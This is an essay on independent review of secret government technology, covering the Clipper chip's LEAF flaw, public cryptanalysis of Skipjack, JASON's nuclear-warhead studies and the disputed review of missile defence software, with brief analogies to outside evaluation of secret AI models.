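Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, wondered how well this rule worked. After an NSA team visited the laboratories to answer questions, he and a colleague posted a summary on the internet with the agency's agreement. Blaze (2011) recalled in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the NSA then invited him to its headquarters, gave him sample cards containing a related chip and, to his surprise, agreed that he could publish whatever he found. He never saw Skipjack's design or the secret details of the LEAF.

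He did not need them, because the receiving chip did not have the sender's serial number or master key and could verify only the LEAF's checksum. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a block of random bits has one chance in 65,536 of passing. A cheat could generate random blocks and test them on his own card until it accepted one. The other party's chip would accept that block too, but police who decrypted it would find meaningless numbers where the key should have been.

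Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, found that each attempt took 38 milliseconds, so finding a block that worked took about 42 minutes on average. With 60 cards it would take less than 45 seconds. This was too slow for most telephone calls, as AT&T stressed, but quite practical for email and stored files. Blaze built a file-storage program to show that it worked.

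A 32-bit checksum would have raised the average attack time on one card from 42 minutes to about five years. But the LEAF had no spare room, so the designers would have had to either leave out part of the encrypted key or make the LEAF longer, which would have meant re-engineering much of the system. NSA told Blaze that it intended to make such attacks harder in later versions.

The flaw harmed the government, which had built Clipper to keep its access to conversations. Users were not harmed, and if anything their conversations became more private. After the New York Times reported the flaw on its front page, NIST (1994) replied that the technology had met its basic design objective of providing secure communications that police could still tap with legal authority. That was true for people who followed the rules, but criminals had no reason to follow them.

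This flaw was outside the cipher, so Brickell and colleagues had not missed it in reviewing Skipjack. They had approved one component and left open whether the whole system would do its job. Anyone who heard only that outside experts had approved Skipjack could easily have thought better of Clipper than the review justified. Kent and Maher, two of the five reviewers, later gave Blaze comments on his draft, so they evidently did not regard his work as an attack on theirs.

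Frankel and Yung's *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* soon reported further attacks on Clipper and on rival escrow designs. Blaze came to believe the scheme would have failed anyway, because it needed a tempting central store of keys and costly hardware at a time when software could encrypt almost for free.

Blaze's arrangement with the NSA would suit a secret AI system fairly well. A company could let outsiders test a model through its ordinary interface, without showing them its code or how it was trained, and promise in advance that they could publish. The NSA had asked Blaze only to play with the card and perhaps think of uses for it, so he might have found nothing if the agency had insisted on choosing his question.

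### What happened when the cipher became public

On 24 June 1998 the NSA declassified Skipjack. According to Schneier (1998), it did so for its own convenience. A military messaging system could use only NSA algorithms, and the agency could not supply the special cards fast enough, so it had to put the algorithms into software, where it could no longer keep them secret.

Academic cryptographers began analysing Skipjack at once. The cipher scrambles a message in 32 rounds, or repeated steps. Attackers usually begin with a version that has fewer rounds, to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. The next day, after several hours of analysis, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) circulated *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, which described an attack on 16 of the 32 rounds.

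Skipjack performs 320 XOR operations, which combine two strings of bits by marking where they differ. In *Initial Observations on Skipjack* (1999), Biham, Biryukov and colleagues removed three of these operations and kept everything else, including all 32 rounds. They could break the altered cipher in seconds on a personal computer, using about 500 messages of their own choosing. They concluded that Skipjack did not have a large margin of safety. Nobody used the altered version, so the result did not endanger real messages, but it showed how much Skipjack's security depended on a few details.

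The same researchers then reached 31 rounds in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005), an extended version of a 1999 paper. Differential cryptanalysis usually involves looking for differences between messages that are likely to survive the scrambling, but they looked for one that could never occur.

They took two messages that differ in only one of their four parts at the start of the fifth round. Working forwards 12 rounds, they showed that the messages must then be identical in their fourth part. Working backwards 12 rounds from a particular difference at the end of round 28, they showed that the fourth parts must differ at that same point. These results contradict each other, so no key can lead from the chosen starting difference to that final one. An attacker can therefore guess a key, use it to undo the outer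 rounds, and discard the guess if it produces the impossible result. Repeating this with enough pairs of messages leaves few possible keys.

This attack takes about 2⁷⁸ steps, so it is only four times faster than trying all 2⁸⁰ keys. A machine doing a trillion steps a second would need nearly 10,000 years, and the attacker would also need billions of chosen messages and over two million terabytes of memory. The attack fails against the full 32 rounds, because with the last round included, discarding the wrong keys takes more work than trying them.

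The reviewers of 1993 were therefore right that the cipher could survive publication. But the public now knew that this particular attack fell just one round short of breaking it, which nobody could have guessed from their report. Schneier thought that either the NSA had not known about the attack, in which case academics had beaten the agency to it, or it understood ciphers so well that it could safely build one that was only just strong enough.

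Researchers studying the published cipher also challenged a claim that the reviewers had passed on from the NSA. Brickell and colleagues had written that the design process removed even properties that hinted at possible weaknesses. Knudsen, Robshaw and Wagner (1999), in *Truncated Differentials and Skipjack*, found several surprising regularities, one of them spanning 24 rounds, and judged that the designers had not achieved this goal. They could not turn the regularities into an attack on the full cipher. But the five reviewers had studied the same structure and reported no such patterns, perhaps because they had so little time.

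The critics made mistakes too. Granboulan (2001) showed that some of the attacks by Knudsen and colleagues were wrong, and repaired their attack on the first half of the cipher. By 2005 Biham and colleagues were listing three of the published attacks, on versions with 24, 25 and 28 rounds, as not working. Anyone who had relied on the earliest public criticism would have thought Skipjack somewhat weaker than it was. Granboulan was able to correct the attacks because he needed neither a clearance nor anyone's permission to work through them.

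Researchers kept learning from Skipjack long after Clipper had failed. Biham and colleagues used impossible differences against other ciphers, and warned designers that the usual proofs of resistance to differential attacks did not cover this method. In *Advanced differential-style cryptanalysis of the NSA's skipjack block cipher*, Kim and Phan (2009) tried newer attacks on Skipjack that the NSA had probably not considered in the 1980s. NIST eventually proposed to drop Skipjack from its approved list. In *New NIST Encryption Guidelines*, Schneier (2016) saw nothing sinister in this, since faster computers had made an 80-bit key too short.

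All this took years and involved a changing group of people who did not have to agree with one another, whereas the five reviewers had to deliver a joint report in five weeks. But Skipjack's designer could give the reviewers a reason for every feature of the cipher. Reviewers of a secret AI model would not have this advantage, because its developers train it on data and cannot explain most of what it has learned.

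## What governments did with JASON's advice

Officials are free to ignore JASON, so even a sound study may change nothing. JASON's influence is easiest to trace in its studies of nuclear warheads, because Congress ordered several of them and the public can read summaries. Even there, the usual evidence is that a decision came soon after a study and that somebody later said the study had caused it. Better evidence would be a government record that cites the study, or a plan that changed when the study arrived.

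### The 1995 study of small nuclear tests

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. In 1995 the Clinton administration was working towards a treaty to ban tests permanently worldwide, and had to decide whether the treaty should allow very small explosions.

The answer depends partly on how a warhead works. Ordinary explosives crush the plutonium pit, which starts a nuclear explosion in the weapon's first stage, the primary. Heavy hydrogen gas inside the pit then fuses, releasing neutrons that greatly increase the explosion's power, a step called boosting. The boosted primary sets off the second stage, which usually supplies most of the energy. If the primary is too weak, the second stage fails.

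In *Nuclear Testing*, Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995) examined the test history, signs of ageing and performance margin of every type of weapon that was to stay in the arsenal. The performance margin is the gap between the lowest yield they expected from the primary and the lowest yield the weapon needed to work. They had plenty of data from more than 1,000 US nuclear tests, about 150 of them on modern weapon types in the previous 20 years. They then considered what tests of different sizes would add.

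The smallest tests under consideration were hydronuclear tests, which release less energy than four pounds of TNT. To keep the yield that low, engineers must alter the primary so drastically that they learn little about how small changes would affect the real weapon. A test of up to 100 tons covers part of what happens before boosting, but Drell and colleagues thought the result could mislead. At about 500 tons, the boost gas ignites and begins to burn, and designers can use the result to estimate with some confidence how the primary would perform at full power.

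Tests of 500 tons had some value, but mostly for checking primaries that the laboratories might rebuild decades later to correct an ageing problem. Testing for a few years and then stopping would not help with those primaries. The United States would have to keep testing indefinitely, under a treaty that limited only the size of tests. If a really serious fault appeared, proving a repair might take an explosion of more than about 10 kilotons. For that case, Drell and colleagues relied on the standard treaty clause that lets a country withdraw when its supreme national interests are at stake.

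The advisers concluded that the weapons were safe and reliable and that the country could accept a permanent test ban. Their main condition was steady support for "stockpile stewardship", the Energy Department's programme to replace testing with inspections, experiments and computer modelling. That condition suited the department, which owned the report. In *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, the activist Greg Mello (1995) had already complained that the department asked JASON to evaluate the programme without asking which projects were essential.

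The department released the summary on 4 August 1995. A week later, Clinton committed the United States to a "true zero yield" nuclear test ban (*Remarks Announcing Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*, 1995). The Independent reported that he had overruled his Pentagon advisers. Finkbeiner credits the JASON study with allowing the administration to sign the treaty.

JASON probably had some influence on the decision, given the timing. But Clinton later attributed the decision to assurances from the energy secretary and the directors of the weapons laboratories (Clinton 1995, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). JASON may have helped persuade the directors, or given the White House a technical reason to overrule the Pentagon, but the evidence for either is weaker than Clinton's own explanation.

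The study did not settle the argument in Congress. One senator quoted its approval of experiments that stop short of a chain reaction to defend tests that opponents wanted to prohibit, but in the same speech he dismissed the study as a political report with largely preordained conclusions.

### How long plutonium lasts

After the United States stopped nuclear testing, it needed another way to find out whether old plutonium pits still worked. The Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories studied the question for five years, and JASON conducted an independent review. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group, says it had asked Senator Jeff Bingaman for a law requiring such a review and that he obtained one.

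In *Pit Lifetime*, Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007) checked the laboratories' work and made no measurements of their own. The laboratories had re-examined records of old underground tests, which used pits of various ages. They had also measured aged plutonium, including samples spiked with a fast-decaying isotope to speed up their aging, and simulated how changes in the metal would affect a primary.

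Radioactive decay slowly turns plutonium into other elements. Hemley and colleagues wrote that if this were the only effect, pits would last from several hundred to over a thousand years. The greater worry was radiation damage to the metal. Irradiated metals in reactors can swell as tiny voids form inside them. Nobody had found such swelling in aged plutonium, and there were theoretical reasons not to expect it. Slow laboratory tests did show that plutonium becomes stronger as it ages, but a pit implodes far faster than that, so it was unclear what this meant for a weapon.

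The laboratories used such findings to estimate each primary's lifetime by comparing its performance margin, M, with the total uncertainty, U. A primary passes as long as M is larger than U. If ageing reduces M by a known amount S each year and U stays the same, the lifetime is T = (M − U)/S.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a primary has a margin of 3 and an uncertainty of 1, and loses 0.01 of margin a year. It will last 200 years. A primary with a margin of only 1.2 will last 20 years. If the uncertainty turns out to be 1.1, the first primary's lifetime falls to 190 years and the second's to 10. The second primary has a short life mainly because its margin barely exceeded the uncertainty when it was new. Raising its margin by 1, perhaps by changing the boost gas, would give it another 100 years without a new pit.

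JASON concluded that most types of primary had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years with respect to plutonium ageing, and that the laboratories had proposed or begun remedies for the others. It still wanted more work on plutonium's strength and more artificial ageing, to provide data on plutonium with an equivalent age of a century or more.

NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency that had paid for the review, summarised it fairly. Its *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006) gave the laboratories' estimate that most pits would last at least 85 years and JASON's estimate of at least 100. Both figures are minimums, so they do not conflict.

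The finding mattered because the government was then planning a new warhead and considering large-scale pit production. In April 2007 an American Physical Society newsletter noted that the finding had cast doubt on the need for the warhead. Scientific American's *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.’s Nuclear Arsenal*, an opinion piece, credits it with significantly reducing the pressure for production. Both judgements are plausible, but neither comes from the officials who made the decisions.

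### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

The new warhead was the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which the government began developing in 2004. Its supporters feared that repeated small repairs would gradually make existing weapons differ from the designs that had passed nuclear tests. They wanted a simpler and safer warhead that the laboratories could certify without a nuclear test. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Nuclear Weapons* (2007) puts the planned budget up to 2012 at $725 million.

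JASON reviewed the new warhead at Congress's request, and the review appeared in September 2007. The Arms Control Association's *Panel Questions Warhead Concept Plausibility* describes the main findings. JASON wrote that "certification is not yet assured" and that NNSA's plan for achieving it needed more work. It was not yet clear how accurately computer models would predict the behaviour of a design that departed from a tested one. JASON wanted a larger role for peer review and more work on how the warhead might fail. It had not been asked whether building the new warhead was better than repairing the old ones.

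The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced the result of JASON's review of the Reliable Replacement Warhead (RRW) under the headline *Independent Scientific Review Confirms Technical Approach to RRW* (2007). The agency's head was pleased that JASON thought it was "on the right track", but the two leading members of the House subcommittee that controlled the programme's funding said the review had raised serious questions.

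Each side had chosen a different part of JASON's advice, which accepted the general approach but doubted that it was ready. NNSA's headline was still misleading, because anyone who read only the headline would not have learned that certification was uncertain. People could check the headline because JASON's own summary was public. If a company published only its own account of an outside review of a secret AI model, readers could not check it this way.

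Finkbeiner wrote that a JASON study helped to doom the Reliable Replacement Warhead. The study was probably only one cause, since the House subcommittee had removed the programme's $89 million from its spending bill months before the study came out. Congress then refused to fund the warhead two years running, according to Lewis in *After the Reliable Replacement Warhead*. In the second year it rejected $10 million, part of which would have paid for work on the open questions about certification. Although JASON had recommended more research, its doubts became an argument for stopping it.

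### The 2009 study and the laboratories' objections

The alternative was to keep extending the lives of existing warheads. In 2009, at the request of a House subcommittee, NNSA asked JASON to compare three ways of doing this. Engineers could refurbish a warhead with nearly identical parts, reuse surplus nuclear components from other warhead types, or replace some or all of the parts with modern designs.

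In the unclassified summary, *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP)* (2009), JASON found no evidence that accumulated changes had made the deployed warheads harder to certify. It expected that approaches like those in use could extend the warheads' lives for decades without loss of confidence. But some proposed safety and security features inside the nuclear part of missile warheads would require reuse or replacement. JASON also warned that the programme for inspecting old weapons was becoming inadequate and that the laboratories risked losing their expertise.

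Kristensen and Oelrich, who wrote for the Federation of American Scientists, read the study as unambiguously rejecting the case for replacing warheads to keep them reliable. That is a fair reading on reliability, but JASON had not ruled out replacing warheads for other reasons.

NNSA endorsed the recommendations but distanced itself from the findings. Its spokesman said that some of the findings gave a different impression when read without the full classified report. The Arms Control Association's *Scientists See Stockpile Lasting for Decades* reports that Michael Turner, the subcommittee's senior Republican, at first joined its Democratic chairman in welcoming the study. In December, Turner asked the directors of the three weapons laboratories for their views. He released their replies in March 2010, less than two weeks before the Obama administration published its nuclear policy.

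Lugo reports in *Lab Chiefs Question JASON Study Summary* that George Miller of Livermore thought the summary understated the risks when read without the classified report. Michael Anastasio of Los Alamos agreed with the study in general but thought people had misinterpreted parts of it. He also argued that learning more about the weapons would not necessarily increase confidence in them. The public could not judge Miller's complaint because the full report was classified.

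The third objection, in Hunter (2010), *Response to Request Regarding JASON Report on Life Extension Options*, was that JASON had studied mainly the nuclear explosive package but stated its findings as if they covered whole warheads. Thomas Hunter ran Sandia, which makes the non-nuclear parts, and he did not believe the weapons could last for decades without modern replacements for those parts. This objection was easier to check than the others, and JASON's summary supports it, because a footnote defines "warhead" to include the non-nuclear components.

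The directors also had a stake in the answer. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Labs Strike Back at Efforts to Halt Nuclear Warhead Innovation* (2010) quotes Mello, who directs the group, accusing them of lobbying for policies that would bring their laboratories more money. The accusation fits Hunter's letter less well, because the letter consists mostly of specific technical comments. The Arms Control Association's *National Lab Directors Respond to JASON Report* also notes that the directors did not call for new warhead designs or renewed testing.

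The policy published in April 2010 gave something to both sides by ruling out further nuclear testing while keeping refurbishment, reuse and replacement all available. The administration asked for $7 billion for NNSA's weapons work, almost 10 per cent more than the year before, and promised another $5 billion over five years. Kramer (2010), in *Lab directors assure Congress that warhead program will work*, reported that the directors told senators in July that they were comfortable with a preference for refurbishing and reusing old parts. Ten of their predecessors had expressed concern about that preference.

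That preference is close to JASON's advice, but the government had been refurbishing warheads this way for years. JASON had probably made it easier to continue. JASON does not always oppose changing a weapon. *JASON on the B61 Life Extension Program* (Young, 2013) describes a 2012 review, also requested by Congress, that was relatively favourable to a plan for modest changes inside the B61 bomb.

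### The 2019 letter on ageing

In a report on the 2019 budget, a Senate committee asked JASON to reassess NNSA's work on plutonium. In the letter accompanying the result, NNSA (2020) explained that the request was too broad for one summer. The agency, JASON and committee staff had agreed on a short letter first and a full study later if they thought it necessary.

In a letter dated November 2019, JASON reported no impending problem. But it warned that the computer models might not be valid for very old pits, and it criticised the laboratories for giving too little priority to research on ageing over the previous decade. It still wanted pit production to resume quickly while the research continued.

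This was an argument for making new plutonium pits as a precaution. Even in the best case, building the factories would take so long that some pits in the arsenal would reach 80 years old. Replacing 4,000 pits at 80 a year would then take roughly 50 years. If production began in 2035, it would finish in 2085, when a pit made in 1985 would be 100 years old. A country that wanted to replace every pit before it turned 100 would therefore have to start fairly soon, even if pits age slowly. The case for starting soon is weaker if the arsenal shrinks, if pits last longer than 100 years, or if engineers can raise the margins of old weapons.

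NNSA told the Senate that it agreed with JASON and was on course to make at least 80 plutonium pits a year during 2030. Defense Daily's *JASONs Endorse Fast Start to New Plutonium Pit Complex* described JASON's letter as endorsing the new factories. However, the unclassified letter does not mention 80 pits a year or the number of factories the country needs. According to Liang, NNSA had already adopted its plan in 2018, so the letter could help justify the plan but cannot have caused it.

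JASON wrote the letter a few months after NNSA had rescued its contract. That timing alone does not make the advice wrong or dishonest, and the letter's criticism of the laboratories also reflected poorly on NNSA, which funds them. The study was short, though its recommendation had large financial consequences. The laboratories had presented their research plan only briefly, and JASON wrote that a detailed assessment would need more information.

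### Where ageing and testing stand in 2026

The full study followed in March 2026 and is less reassuring than the 2006 one. JASON reported that scientists had begun to observe some effects of ageing after 2010, and its summary does not repeat the 100-year estimate or give any other lifetime. JASON expects updated assessments for each type of weapon by 2030.

Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026) slightly overstates its case in concluding that little, if anything, has changed since 2006. The group's comparison of the study with NNSA's draft environmental review of January 2026 is better supported. The draft review stated that many ageing pits would need replacing in the coming years, whereas JASON recommended production capabilities that "may be needed", and its summary gives no date by which the pits must be replaced. Fretwell (2026), in *Once secret report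 on atomic weapons production released as greens fight*, reported that NNSA rejected the campaigners' view that the study helped their case against the factories.

The study has not visibly slowed the programme. Congress still requires a capacity of 80 pits a year, and earlier in 2026 officials were confident that Los Alamos could make 100 pits by 2028. NNSA's working estimate for the other factory, in South Carolina, is $25 billion. In October, *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) reported that the agency was pursuing various ways to speed up production. Spaulding and Asplund oppose the expansion, but Liang's account also gives no sign that NNSA has reduced its plans. The deputy energy secretary had ordered an internal review of the programme in August 2025, before JASON finished, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico was suing for a copy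 in July 2026.

Testing was debated again in late 2025, when President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Energy Department already does many forms of non-explosive testing, and that later statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary had not clarified the order. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported a common view among specialists that if the United States tested, other countries would too, and would use the chance to catch up.

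In August 2026 Nuclear Watch New Mexico said the worldwide moratorium on nuclear testing was still in place. On 30 September NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests abroad (NNSA, 2026).

The 1995 study is still a reason to doubt that small tests would be worth much. But Drell and colleagues assumed the United States would not develop new warhead designs. Nuclear Watch New Mexico says all the planned pits are for new designs, and the 1995 conclusions do not automatically apply to those. JASON most recently advised giving priority to experiments that compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Drell and colleagues also supported. The main new equipment for these experiments is behind schedule, and JASON wants the experiments done by 2030 if possible and by 2035 at the latest.

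### Two cancelled weapons

JASON's admirers often mention the projects it helped to stop. One was the hafnium bomb, a proposed weapon that would release energy stored in the nuclei of a form of hafnium. Its backers promised a weapon the size of a hand grenade with the power of a small atomic bomb.

Peter Zimmerman, the former State Department official who had paid JASON $20,000 to examine the idea, wrote that JASON found fatal flaws and Congress soon killed the programme, saving tens of millions of dollars or more. POGO quotes these claims from his letter to the Washington Post in April 2019, when JASON was about to lose its contract. If he is right, the review saved at least 1,000 times what it cost. But Zimmerman had commissioned the review and was writing to defend JASON. His estimate also holds only if the programme would have continued without the review, and Congress could have had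 other reasons to stop it.

The other was a rail gun for the army, which would have used electric current to fire projectiles along a pair of metal rails. Finkbeiner reports that JASON thought it could outperform ordinary artillery, but that making it small enough for a tank "would require too many miracles". She writes that the Pentagon's research and engineering office cancelled the programme on this advice. This is a more direct claim of influence than most, because she names the office that decided and gives the technical reason. She does not give the programme's actual or projected cost.

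JASON's members told her that they had saved the government billions of dollars on technologies that do not work, a claim she presents as speculation. It may be true, since one large weapons programme can cost that much, but the two named cases are far from enough to establish it.

### Why the known cases mislead

JASON does not track what happens to its studies, at least half of them are secret, and sponsors usually describe its influence only in general terms. Most published examples of that influence therefore come from people with a reason to remember them.

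Outsiders can greatly overestimate JASON's influence if studies that changed a decision become public more often than studies that didn't. Suppose 20 of 100 studies changed a decision, and half of those become public but only a tenth of the other 80 do. Outsiders will hear of ten successes and eight failures, and may conclude that JASON changes more than half the decisions it advises on, when the true share in this hypothetical example is a fifth.

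Secrecy can also hide successes. An official who drops a bad idea after a JASON briefing has little reason to publicize it, and if the project was classified he may not be allowed to. The warhead studies are well known partly because campaigners and members of Congress wanted to use them, so they probably caused more public argument than a typical JASON study. They may also have had more influence, since Congress had ordered several of them and could act on the results itself.

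Even when Congress bars new money for a programme until JASON has reviewed it, this guarantees only that the agency obtains a review. The agency can receive the money once JASON has reported, whatever it found, unless Congress reads the findings and is willing to withhold the money because of them. Finkbeiner gives no example of Congress imposing this condition.

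## How reviewers come to share a programme's interests

Reviewers can serve a programme's interests without being dishonest. Some depend on the programme for their work, and others want it to succeed. A dispute over missile defence software in the late 1990s concerned reviewers' dependence, while JASON's design for an electronic barrier in Vietnam is an example of reviewers wanting a programme to succeed.

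### Nira Schwartz's allegation

In September 1995 the defence contractor TRW hired an engineer, Nira Schwartz, who helped evaluate software for a new kill vehicle. The software was supposed to measure features of the infrared signal from each object in space, compare them with what simulations had predicted, and rank the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead.

GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) describes what happened next. Schwartz tested a planned addition to the software, a Kalman filter, which estimates a quantity from noisy measurements. In February 1996 she told TRW that the filter could not extract the features it needed, and demanded that the company inform the Pentagon. TRW fired her in March, and in April she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and share any money recovered.

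She later widened the suit to cover the basic software and a test in June 1997, one of the early fly-bys that Wright described. Boeing, by then TRW's lead contractor, supplied the sensor. Its cooling system did not chill the detectors enough, its power supply created electrical noise, and it produced false alarms at more than 200 times the rate Boeing had specified. TRW still reported that its software, run on the ground after the test, had picked out the mock warhead. The two companies called the test a success and the sensor's performance excellent.

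### A team from inside missile defence

The Justice Department had to decide whether to join Schwartz's suit, so a Pentagon criminal investigator looked into her claims. Nichols Research, a company that helped the missile defence programme oversee its contractors, ran TRW's software on 48 simulated attacks. The software met Boeing's requirements in 45 of them, but Nichols had given it nearly perfect advance information about what each object would look like and had not used the flight data. The investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective and asked for an independent panel.

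The programme office turned to the Phase One Engineering Team, an advisory group that the SDI Organization had set up in 1988. The group's director found five scientists for the review: two from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, two from Livermore, where Brilliant Pebbles had begun, and one from the Aerospace Corporation. All three institutions were federally funded centres that the group regularly drew on for missile defence work.

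The office set the five reviewers' task, though it did not choose them. They had two months and were to use whatever data were available. The formal statement of work defined the task as checking the software's consistency and correctness, but the head of missile defence evidently expected reassurance. *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members* (Godfrey, 2007) quotes him as writing at the time that the review was narrowly defined "to provide confidence" to the programme manager that the kill vehicle would perform as required.

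The team wrote its own version of the main parts of TRW's software, but Boeing and then TRW had already processed the data it received. This data was about a third of the sensor's signals, covering 17 seconds of the flight. The team used 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations to work out what each object should look like. In January 1999 it reported essentially the same results as TRW.

This was good evidence that TRW had done its calculations correctly, but much weaker evidence that the software had found the warhead, because any mistake the companies had made in preparing the data would have affected both sets of results. Someone who evaluated an AI model from transcripts its developer had selected would have the same problem.

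A team member told GAO that using the companies' data was appropriate because Schwartz had not accused them of tampering with the raw data. That is a fair answer to her complaint, but the investigator had also pointed out discrepancies between TRW's successive reports on the test. The team accepted TRW's explanations for them without rerunning the simulations.

The team did report weaknesses. It called the software fragile, because its performance could fall sharply if the real objects did not look as predicted, and it thought that one module might do more harm than good. Even so, the team concluded in its summary that the software was well designed and worked properly, with only some refinement or redesign needed. It also predicted success in a coming intercept test if the targets behaved as expected. That prediction went untested because Boeing chose a rival kill vehicle before the test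 took place.

In March 1999 the Justice Department decided not to join the suit. It relied mainly on the reviews by Nichols and the team, but also considered the views of two Army legal offices. One office had cited the same two reviews. The other had probably been influenced by the first, and its lawyer on the case had read neither review. The technical case behind the four opinions therefore rested on two reviews, both from groups that worked for missile defence.

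### What GAO concluded

Senator Charles Grassley and Representative Howard Berman asked GAO to examine the affair. In February 2002 GAO reported that the team had not proved or disproved TRW's claim, because it had neither processed the raw data nor developed its own predictions. GAO did not settle the question either, because it lacked the engineers and computers to repeat the analysis. It found that Boeing and TRW had disclosed the test's main problems to the programme office, but did not put some of them in writing until April 1998.

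GAO mostly reported other people's views of the team's independence. Programme officials had relied on rules requiring federally funded centres to be objective and free of conflicts of interest. The team's director said its reviews gave the technical truth regardless of what the office wanted to hear, and Justice Department officials had no reason to doubt its members. But officials of the National Academy of Sciences and the American Physical Society called the members "insiders" who were unlikely to be overly critical, and recommended a panel that included both supporters and critics of the programme.

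The official who requested the review told GAO that he wanted people who already understood the subject and could finish quickly. This was a reasonable aim, but the review took about eight months instead of two, and eight months was probably enough time to brief a few outsiders. Conflict-of-interest rules also do little about a shared outlook, or about a laboratory's need to keep its main customer.

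Ghosroy (2005), who had been GAO's lead technical analyst on the case, told Berman that GAO had avoided his question. Berman had asked whether TRW or anyone connected with it had falsified or covered up data, but GAO asked whether the contractors had disclosed the test's key results and limitations. Ghosroy also accused a GAO lawyer of blocking the staff's efforts to answer Berman's question about the team's independence.

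GAO denied the accusations, and Ghosroy admitted that he had agreed to the report before it came out. But the published report does address the narrower question. That change mattered because a contractor could tell its programme office about every problem with a test and still exaggerate the result. Godfrey also records Ghosroy's claim that TRW's software grew out of research at Lincoln Laboratory. If so, two of the five reviewers were judging a method that their own employer had helped to develop.

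### Postol's charge against MIT's laboratory

Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, learned about the case from a newspaper article in March 2000. The Pentagon investigator had blacked out parts of a draft of the team's report and faxed the pages to Schwartz. GAO's *DOD Security Classification* (2001) reports that the investigator did this without the required check by the missile defence office, and that Schwartz gave Postol documents when he invited her to a workshop at MIT.

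In May 2000 Postol wrote to the White House, alleging that the programme office and its contractors had tampered with the data to hide that the simplest decoys could defeat the system, and had then cut the number of decoys in later tests for the same reason. A companion GAO report, also titled *Missile Defense* (2002), found that the programme manager had reduced the number of decoys after a panel led by the president of the Institute for Defense Analyses advised that hitting a target was hard enough without them. Officials and contractors had argued about the decision, but the panel's advice gives it an innocent explanation.

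Postol then accused Lincoln Laboratory's managers of knowing that the team's report was fraudulent and failing to tell federal investigators. Government Executive's *University investigates possible missile defense study cover-up* (2003) quotes him as calling it potentially "the most serious fraud that we've seen at a great American university". He was less clear about the scientists themselves, calling their report fraudulent but also writing that he had not accused its Lincoln authors of misconduct.

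MIT had a lot to lose, because its Pentagon contract to run the laboratory was worth $319 million a year, according to The New York Times. Postol told the newspaper that the Pentagon was threatening this contract to make MIT follow a security agency's orders in an investigation of him. MIT's president, Charles Vest, publicly raised questions about that investigation. The FBI and GAO later found that the Pentagon had acted properly in classifying parts of Postol's letter, and the FBI accepted that he had believed the information was unclassified.

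In 2002 MIT asked one of its professors, Edward Crawley, to find out whether the charges deserved a full investigation. In his first draft, he concluded that they did not. After Postol objected, Crawley identified six unresolved questions and recommended a full investigation. MIT found three experts with the necessary clearances.

*Provost Responds to Professor Postol's Allegations* (Brown, 2005) describes how the Missile Defense Agency kept the three experts from starting their work. The agency ruled in April 2003 that MIT's own inquiry report contained secrets, and denied that the experts had a need to know them. As a result, they could not even read the questions they were supposed to answer. MIT appealed repeatedly, but the agency kept refusing on grounds of national security.

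The documents contained real secrets, but the agency also had a view on the merits of the case. In 2004 its director wrote that Postol seemed to be misusing the academic process to revive challenges that others had already found baseless. The agency was deciding who could investigate a study that its predecessor had commissioned. Schwartz had lost her lawsuit in 2003, partly because the Pentagon withheld documents as state secrets.

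### The 2007 finding

The Pentagon finally agreed to conduct the investigation itself in 2006. It appointed Brendan Godfrey, the director of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, and at MIT's request brought in Norman Augustine to help ensure that Godfrey was impartial. The two men had full access to the secret documents and questioned nearly 50 people.

Neither was a complete outsider. The Air Force sponsored Lincoln Laboratory, and Augustine had run the arms maker Lockheed Martin and sat on MIT's governing board. Augustine disclosed his past connections and observed that missile defence has "but one customer", so anyone who knows the subject has probably worked in it. A sponsor looking for expert reviewers will therefore mostly find people who have worked for it.

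Godfrey found no research misconduct. Federal policy defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and excludes honest error. He thought the team should have mentioned the sensor's faults, and that the same omission in a journal article might have been misconduct. But the two Lincoln authors replied that they had written for about ten readers, that people involved in the test already knew about the faults, and that the sensor had still produced adequate data. Godfrey accepted all three points. He also called the favourable sentence in the team's summary "overly generous", but noted that the next paragraphs listed the software's weaknesses.

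Critics had also asked why the team used only 17 seconds of data. Godfrey's colleagues found about seven more usable seconds. In those seconds the software had still ranked the warhead first, but the probability it gave one of the decoys rose sharply towards the end. Godfrey considered the choice of 17 seconds a matter of professional judgement.

Godfrey was lenient partly because he treated the 1997 flight as an experiment. Engineers who are still learning how a sensor works can reasonably drop noisy data and adjust their predictions, as long as they say so, but they have less freedom to do this when verifying that a system works. Yet missile defence officials had said the test demonstrated that the system could discriminate, and Godfrey found those statements too broad for the evidence.

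Postol had made mistakes too. He had argued that the team could not have found an oscillation in the warhead's signal, because the team's own graphs did not show one. Godfrey found that the oscillation was there, but that the censored copy Postol had used left out the graphs' scales. Postol also thought the companies had removed a balloon that looked like the warhead. The missing object was a small, faint decoy that the software was very unlikely to mistake for the warhead. Secrecy had protected the team from informed criticism, but it had also left its members open to accusations they could not fully answer in public.

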